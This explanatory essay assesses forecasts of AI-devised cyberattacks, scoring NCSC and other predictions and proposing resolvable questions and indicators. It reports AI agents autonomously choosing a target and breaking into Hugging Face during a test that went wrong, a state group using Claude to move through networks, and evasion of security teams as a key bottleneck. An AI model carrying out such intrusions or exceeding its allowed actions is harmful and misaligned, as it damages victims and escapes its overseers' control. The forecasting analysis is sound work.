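Changing the target can be simpler. After AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Exposing less is sensible because defenders may still be able to stop the Astra models from breaking in from outside, which Zero Energy did not properly test.

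### Why unreliable AI may burden defenders more

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, doubts that defenders can benefit as freely as attackers. In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), he argues that attackers get an unambiguous signal when something works, but defenders often do not. According to Martin, Chismon's other main reason is that defenders act on the live systems they are trying to protect. An update can disable remote access for the whole staff, and a new firewall rule can stop the company taking orders.

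Someone therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. Chismon wrote that some directors consider an outage equally bad whether an intruder or the company's own defences caused it, though they can only call someone to complain if it was the defences.

Withers makes the same comparison in terms of risk. An attacker can run an unreliable system a hundred times and benefit from one success, while a defender whose system is wrong once in a hundred times may have to answer for disruption on one working day in a hundred. Attackers can also try to trick automated defences into harming their owners, for example by locking out legitimate staff. The more authority a defensive system has, the more damage this can do.

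Cost may favour attackers too. Suppose a council runs 400 systems and a thorough AI examination of each costs $100. The council pays $40,000 to examine them all, while an attacker who picks four pays $400. But Withers notes that the price of a given level of AI ability had been falling at least tenfold a year. If this continues, everyone will be able to afford last year's best examination, though attackers may already be using this year's.

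Withers spends more space on the dangers than on the benefits, explaining that this is because a shift in the attackers' favour would matter more, not necessarily because the evidence for the dangers is stronger. Chismon, writing a year later, also believes that defenders can already do a lot with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarising threat reports. Britain is planning a more ambitious use, a national system of AI agents that find and fix weaknesses, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*.

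Better defence affects timing mainly by delaying the first successful AI-devised attack on a hardened target, which it can do without stopping a model from being able to devise one. It may even encourage invention, because an attacker whose old methods fail has more reason to pay for new ones. The standard for a "hardened" network also rises over time. The Frontier Model Forum observes that an advanced capability today may become ordinary defensive practice later, so a hardened network in 2028 could be much harder to enter than one built in 2026.

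### Disagreements about facts and about the word "novel"

Suppose a cook who has never seen a persimmon makes it into chutney by her usual method for plums. One guest calls it a new dish, and another calls it plum chutney made with a different fruit. They agree on how she made it, and tasting more of it won't settle their disagreement.

People can disagree about Zero Energy even when they agree on every detail of what the models did, because they define a new strategy differently. Someone who counts adaptation to an unfamiliar target as novel can say that AI has already devised new strategies in tests, while someone who requires a kind of attack that no expert has seen can say that it hasn't.

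| Disagreement | Facts or meaning? | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether success on undefended networks carries over to defended ones | Facts | Tests against security teams that respond |
| Whether evasion will improve as planning has | Facts | The same evasion tests on successive models |
| Whether attackers will use AI to invent strategies | Facts | Records of what they asked AI to do |
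| Whether defenders can repair flaws before attackers use them | Facts | The time to repair compared with the time to attack |
| Whether a combination of old techniques is new | Meaning | An agreed definition |
| Whether adapting a familiar approach is enough | Meaning | An agreed definition |
| Whether models can originate anything | Both | A definition first, then tests |

Tests on real products, such as Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, help answer the factual questions, but whether a successful attack counts as new still depends partly on how the person judging it defines "new".

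The objection that AI can only recombine existing ideas, not invent new ones, often changes from a claim about what AI can do into a claim about what "invention" means. The mathematical results of 2026 refuted the prediction that AI would never solve a problem that had defeated human experts. Critics can still call every success recombination, however surprising, but no result could refute that use of the word, so it gives no reason to expect a late shift.

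## How past forecasts fared and how to judge new ones

Some forecasts about AI and cyberattacks have now reached their deadlines. Forecasters were mostly right that attackers would use AI to speed up familiar methods, but they underestimated how soon AI could run a whole attack. Other forecasts were too vague to check.

### The 2018 report

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018) covered dangers that researchers had already demonstrated or that seemed plausible within five years. In one scenario, AI chooses targets, evades detection and responds creatively when the target's behaviour changes. Forecasters still discuss a similar shift.

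The five-year period covered by the 2018 report ended in February 2023 without a public example. The first documented large campaign in which AI did most of the work came two and a half years later, and people still chose its targets. But the report described what might happen without giving a probability, so its timing is too vague to score.

The report also predicted that AI-enabled attacks would be finely targeted and hard to attribute. Most of the attacks recorded in 2026 were not finely targeted, as agents tried to exploit old weaknesses at many organisations. The prediction about attribution has held up better. Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had broken into its systems, but didn't know whose they were until OpenAI came forward.

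### The UK probability yardstick

British intelligence assessments use a standard scale, the probability yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, which gives each verbal term a numerical range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
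| Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain | About 95% or more |

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, states that the agency applies the scale to every assessment, judgement or prediction. On that scale, "unlikely" means roughly a three in ten chance, but readers who don't know the ranges may take it to mean that the event won't happen.

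Even with the ranges, a single forecast is hard to score. One common method is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

score = (p − x)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If "unlikely" means 30%, a forecast of "unlikely" scores 0.09 when the event fails to happen and 0.49 when it happens. The second score is poor, but it doesn't show that the forecaster was wrong to say 30%, because about six of every 20 events that an agency calls unlikely should happen.

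A "realistic possibility" is even less informative. At 45%, it scores 0.20 if the event doesn't happen and 0.30 if it does, so the agency does about equally well either way. The scale also doesn't define the event, so two people can agree that "likely" means 55–75% and still disagree about whether an attack was "advanced".

### The NCSC's forecast of January 2024

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which looked two years ahead, correctly predicted that the threat up to 2025 would come from improved versions of existing methods. Insurance Times reports that the agency's annual review of October 2025 found attackers using AI largely to improve existing techniques. The NCSC was in effect judging its own forecast, but Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign also describes mostly familiar tools.

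The agency also considered more advanced uses of AI unlikely before 2025. No public case contradicts this, though "more advanced" is a loose standard.

The forecast was less accurate about what would hold attackers back. The NCSC thought it highly likely that only groups with good training data, expertise and resources would manage sophisticated uses of AI. The first large case did involve a state-sponsored group, but that group used Anthropic's ordinary coding tool and didn't need to train its own model. The NCSC had partly allowed for this, as it saw a realistic possibility that such barriers would matter less as better models spread.

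A table in the assessment estimated how much AI would help different attackers with each stage of an attack. For *lateral movement* (spreading from one machine to others), it predicted minimal help for skilled groups and none for novices. By September 2025, the espionage group was letting Claude choose where to try stolen passwords. The prediction for skilled groups therefore looks too low, but nobody can say by how much because the table rated help only in words.

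The NCSC assumed in its assessment that no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" would occur, and gave artificial general intelligence, a system that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks, as its example. Without that example, the assumption might have been vague enough to excuse almost any error. No breakthrough on that scale occurred in the two years, so the forecast can still be judged against what happened.

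### Fully automated attacks before 2027

In its May 2025 assessment, the NCSC made the prediction most relevant to AI-devised strategies. It judged that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely to be developed in the period "to 2027". It also said that skilled people would need to stay involved, but gave no probability for this.

The strongest counterexample to the NCSC's forecast is the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, in which AI agents chose the target, found several unknown flaws and broke in without a person directing them. On its plainest reading, the forecast was wrong. Someone could argue that the attack wasn't advanced, because it also relied on exposed login details. The intrusion was also a developer's test that went wrong, and the NCSC may have had hostile groups in mind, but its assessment didn't limit the prediction to deliberate attacks.

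If only a deliberate attack counts, the forecast has held so far. Google's "fully automated" case from November involved real criminals, but the attack exploited flaws that already had fixes and left obvious traces. The deadline also matters on this reading, because "to 2027" could mean until 1 January 2027, less than four weeks away, or until the end of that year.

The statement about skilled people has aged worse, since two models needed no human help to solve AISI's Zero Energy range.

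The assessment's more modest predictions did better:

- It considered it highly likely that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods, not by creating new kinds of attack. This autumn's incidents fit that description.
- It was almost certain that AI tools would make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, and they have.
- It thought AI would highly likely improve the discovery of zero-days by skilled groups able to adapt or build their own models. The improvement came, but general-purpose models such as Claude Mythos Preview supplied much of it.
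- It saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for cyber defence by 2027. Britain has so far allocated £60 million to the first phase of its national network of defensive agents, according to Martin, so this looks safe.

In the same assessment, the NCSC warned that "technical surprise is likely". This was good advice, but nobody can score it as a forecast because the NCSC didn't say what would count as a surprise.

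### Warnings in 2026

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 said that AI could not yet carry out cyberattacks autonomously. This described the present and matched the public evidence, since the best models were still failing all of Irregular's simulated operations. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", and in July the agents broke into Hugging Face. A reader who took the report as current in August would have been misled.

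The Five Eyes agencies made a similar point in June, saying that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years" (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). The history of the February report supports this. However, with the word "can", the claim is hard to get wrong, because a single outdated assumption would make it true.

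The same warning predicted that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months. The line Martin quotes doesn't define the transformation, so the prediction is too vague to score. Computer Weekly's headline turned the warning into a third claim, that AI-powered attacks might be months away, although such attacks had already happened in 2025.

As of 3 November, according to Martin, experts had still not seen exploitation rise to match the surge in security fixes. But three weeks later Martin reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that had begun in September, which suggests that an increase can go on for weeks before the public hears about it.

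### The outlook to 2028

In its annual review of November 2026, the NCSC said it was highly likely that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. It also found it "highly likely" that China, Russia and other states would by then "routinely use AI cyber to achieve their geopolitical goals" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *NCSC annual review*). Neither forecast is due yet. The first is easier to score because one well-documented attack would settle it, while nobody has said how often states would have to use AI for the second to count as "routinely".

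Headlines about the first forecast soon left out its probability. The headline on the NCSC's own news release said that Britain was "facing" AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), an Associated Press story, has "will face" in its headline and "will likely face" in its first sentence. On the yardstick, "highly likely" means 80–90% and "likely" means 55–75%, but the headlines present the attacks as certain. They also omit ransomware, so a wider range of attacks would count as fulfilling the forecast.

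The same story confirms that the NCSC expects attackers to use AI more to improve and scale existing tactics than to find new vulnerabilities. It attributes this forecast to the annual review, not to the agency's separate assessment for the period to 2028, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026). Martin reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, made much the same argument when he launched the review, saying the risk had grown because attackers could now exploit long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us".

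This prediction is about attackers' habits and doesn't imply that AI can't find new flaws. ABC News also mentions two critical flaws that AI had helped discover a week earlier in a programming language used by 70% of the world's websites.

The annual review also predicts that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who control the systems and can change them, but it warns that this advantage "is not a given". The NCSC's Dave Chismon had argued in September that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders. Both can be right, since defenders may be slow to use their advantage, but neither claim can be tested without a measure of advantage.

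### Whether the NCSC changed its judgement in December

The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a blog post by Peter Haigh, came out on 1 December, the same day AISI published the Zero Energy results. According to KBY Technologies, Haigh calls the results "a significant step up in cyber capability" but warns against treating them as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today".

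The agency has changed its judgement of what AI can do. In May 2025 it wrote that skilled people would have to stay involved, but it now accepts that the best models found and carried out a complex attack by themselves. It also considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks, especially those that don't meet its security standards.

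The post gives much the same advice as before, though with more urgency, and predicts that attacks of this kind will be detectable. It is also consistent with the November prediction that attackers will mostly scale up existing tactics, because criminals can keep using old attacks even when a model is capable of an original one.

The December post is harder to score than the formal assessments because "possible" isn't a term on the yardstick and "a proportion" of networks could mean 2% or 60%. Its prediction that comparable ability will likely reach open models during 2027 is more useful. It has a date, and a tester could check it by running open-weight models on Zero Energy.

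The record so far looks like this:

| Forecast | Stated probability | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 report: AI that adapts creatively during attacks, plausible within five years | None | Too vague to score |
| NCSC, 2024: the threat to 2025 comes from existing methods | None | Right |
| NCSC, 2024: more advanced uses before 2025 | Unlikely | Right |
| NCSC, 2025: existing methods, not new kinds of attack, to 2027 | Highly likely | Right so far |
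| NCSC, 2025: fully automated advanced attacks to 2027 | Unlikely | Wrong, unless only deliberate attacks count |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026: AI can't yet attack autonomously | None | Right when published, outdated within months |
| Five Eyes, June 2026: risk assumptions can expire in months | None | Right, but hard to get wrong |
| Five Eyes, June 2026: transformation in months | None | Too vague to score |
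| NCSC, November 2026: AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely | Not yet due |
| NCSC, December 2026: comparable ability in open models during 2027 | Likely | Not yet due |

### Writing a question that can be resolved

Suppose a builder says a kitchen will probably be finished by spring. In April it has cupboards and a working sink, but the oven is still in its box. The builder and the owner disagree about whether the kitchen is finished and when spring began. They could have avoided the argument by agreeing that a named inspector would check on 1 April whether every appliance worked.

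A forecast about AI attacks should specify an event, an exact deadline and who will decide the outcome. It should also give a numerical probability and explain how awkward cases will be judged, for example if the tester stops publishing results.

Before relying on a question, a forecaster should test it on past events. If two careful people can't agree on whether the Hugging Face intrusion would have counted, they will probably disagree about the next incident too. The NCSC could have improved its 2025 forecast this way, by asking whether an accidental attack would count and whether the deadline fell at the start or the end of 2027.

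### Four separate dates

People who forecast when AI will "start" devising attacks may have any of four dates in mind:

- *Ability* is when an AI system can first do it.
- *Access* is when attackers can first obtain such a system without effective safeguards.
- *Use* is when somebody first carries out such an attack on a real target.
- *Public detection* is when published evidence first shows that it happened.

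These dates can be far apart. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign in September 2025 and described it publicly in November. If open-weight models take several months to catch up, access will also come well after the first successful test. Attackers may start using the new methods even later, because those whose old methods work have little reason to change them.

The order isn't fixed. A state might steal a model long before comparable open-weight models exist. In the Hugging Face case, a real intrusion using a model that outsiders couldn't obtain happened before the public knew that the models could do this.

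Separating the dates can also explain why forecasters seem to disagree. Suppose someone is 90% confident that AI will have an ability by a certain date. If the ability exists, there is an 80% chance that attackers have access to it by then. If they have access, there is a 60% chance that they use it, and if they use it, a 50% chance that the public finds out in time. The chance that all four happen is:

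0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.216

The same person can therefore be 90% sure of the ability and only about 22% sure that the public will see it used. The percentages are invented, and the calculation leaves out routes such as a stolen model, but a gap like this is typical of a long chain of steps.

### Choosing indicators for the weakest step

A good *indicator* is an observation that a forecaster can make before the event and that would change the forecast. Many available measures fail this test. For instance, forecasters can tell from the number of security updates that people are finding more flaws, but they can learn little from it about whether AI can plan an attack.

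Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* offers a better way to choose. It draws on more than 12,000 real cases of people using or trying to use AI in cyberattacks to derive seven typical patterns of attack. It then identifies the bottlenecks in each pattern, the stages that require the most time, effort or expertise from attackers, and presents 50 challenges to test whether AI could reduce those requirements.

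Bottlenecks deserve the most attention because that is where a given speedup saves the most time. Suppose an operation takes a team 100 hours, with ten spent on studying the target, 60 on avoiding detection and 30 on everything else. If AI makes studying the target ten times faster, the team saves nine hours. If it only halves the time needed to avoid detection, the team saves 30. An impressive score on studying targets would therefore matter less than a modest improvement in avoiding detection.

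Google DeepMind also noted that existing tests often neglected evasion and *persistence* (keeping access to a network over time). Evasion still looks like the weakest step, since scores on Irregular's evasion tasks have hardly changed.

The most useful indicators therefore differ for each of the four dates:

| Date | Indicator to watch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Results against security teams that respond, and evasion scores for successive models | Abilities of unreleased models |
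| Access | Open-weight models' results on the same tests | Stolen models and bypassed safeguards |
| Use | Developers' records of what attackers asked AI to do | Models that attackers run privately |
| Public detection | Incident reports with logs of the AI's instructions and reasoning | Attacks that nobody notices or publishes |

The framework is limited because its patterns come from known attacks, and an original strategy might avoid the stage that the researchers considered a bottleneck. The step at which models are weakest also changes. In 2024 it was finding flaws, which the best models now do routinely, so an indicator chosen that year would have become useless well before the Zero Energy results.

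### One vague forecast as four questions

The prediction that "AI will soon outwit human security teams with attacks of its own" is less clear than it sounds, because it doesn't specify how soon, how often, or which of the four dates it refers to.

A forecaster can first define a *qualifying attack*. An AI system receives only a goal, and no person supplies the plan or helps during the attack. The system starts outside a hardened network and reaches its objective before a human security team, working normally, removes it. Independent reviewers then examine the full record and judge whether the system adapted its plan to the target or copied a known playbook. The forecaster can now ask four questions:

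| Date | Question |
|---|---|
| Ability | By 31 December 2027, will a government AI institute or an independent testing company report that a model carried out a qualifying attack in at least five of ten attempts on one cyber range? |
| Access | Will an open-weight model released by 30 June 2028 do the same on that range, according to results published by the end of 2028? |
| Use | Will a person or group use AI to carry out a qualifying attack on a real organisation by 31 December 2028, according to evidence published by the end of 2031? |
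| Public detection | Will enough evidence to confirm such an attack be public by 31 December 2028? |

The question about use allows three more years for evidence to emerge because investigators may need that long to discover what happened. Without the extra time, it would be the same as the question about public detection. A forecaster's probability for public detection should be no higher than for use, since the public can't confirm an attack that didn't happen.

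Zero Energy wouldn't have resolved the first question as "yes", because the range had no security team and the models didn't have to break in from outside. The Hugging Face intrusion wouldn't have resolved the third as "yes", because nobody ordered it. A forecaster worried about accidents should ask about them separately. Otherwise, an incident during testing could resolve a question meant to be about criminals.

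If nobody builds a suitable cyber range by the end of 2027, the answer to the first question is "no", even if AI systems have the ability. This is a drawback of relying on published tests. Forecasters can reduce it by separately estimating how likely such a test is to take place and how likely an AI system is to succeed if it does.

### When a test falls early

AISI expected the Zero Energy test to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). But a model solved it the first time it was used. Forecasters who shared AISI's expectation should revise their forecasts, and can estimate by how much.

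Suppose the forecaster had put a 30% chance on the view that new ranges now last only months, and 70% on the view that they last more than a year. An immediate success might have a 50% chance under the first view and 10% under the second. After the success, the probability of the first view is:

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.68

It has more than doubled, but the slower view still has about a one in three chance.

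When a milestone arrives earlier than forecast, the effect on later dates depends on why the forecast was wrong. Suppose someone expected one milestone after 24 months and a harder one 24 months after that, but the first arrived after only 12. If the models were better at the start than the forecaster realised, the second milestone should still take another 24 months. If they are improving twice as fast as expected, it should take another 12. Cyber forecasts have involved both kinds of error, because small token budgets hid some of the models' existing ability and newer estimates also suggest faster growth.

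An early result should change only the forecasts it bears on. Zero Energy is a good reason to bring forward estimates of when AI can find its own way through a hardened network, and of when open-weight models can do the same. It is a much weaker reason to bring forward estimates of when AI can evade a security team. Forecasters should also decide in advance what would make them expect the shift later. If defenders keep catching the next two leading models on monitored ranges, the estimate for defended networks should move later, even if those models solve harder undefended ranges.
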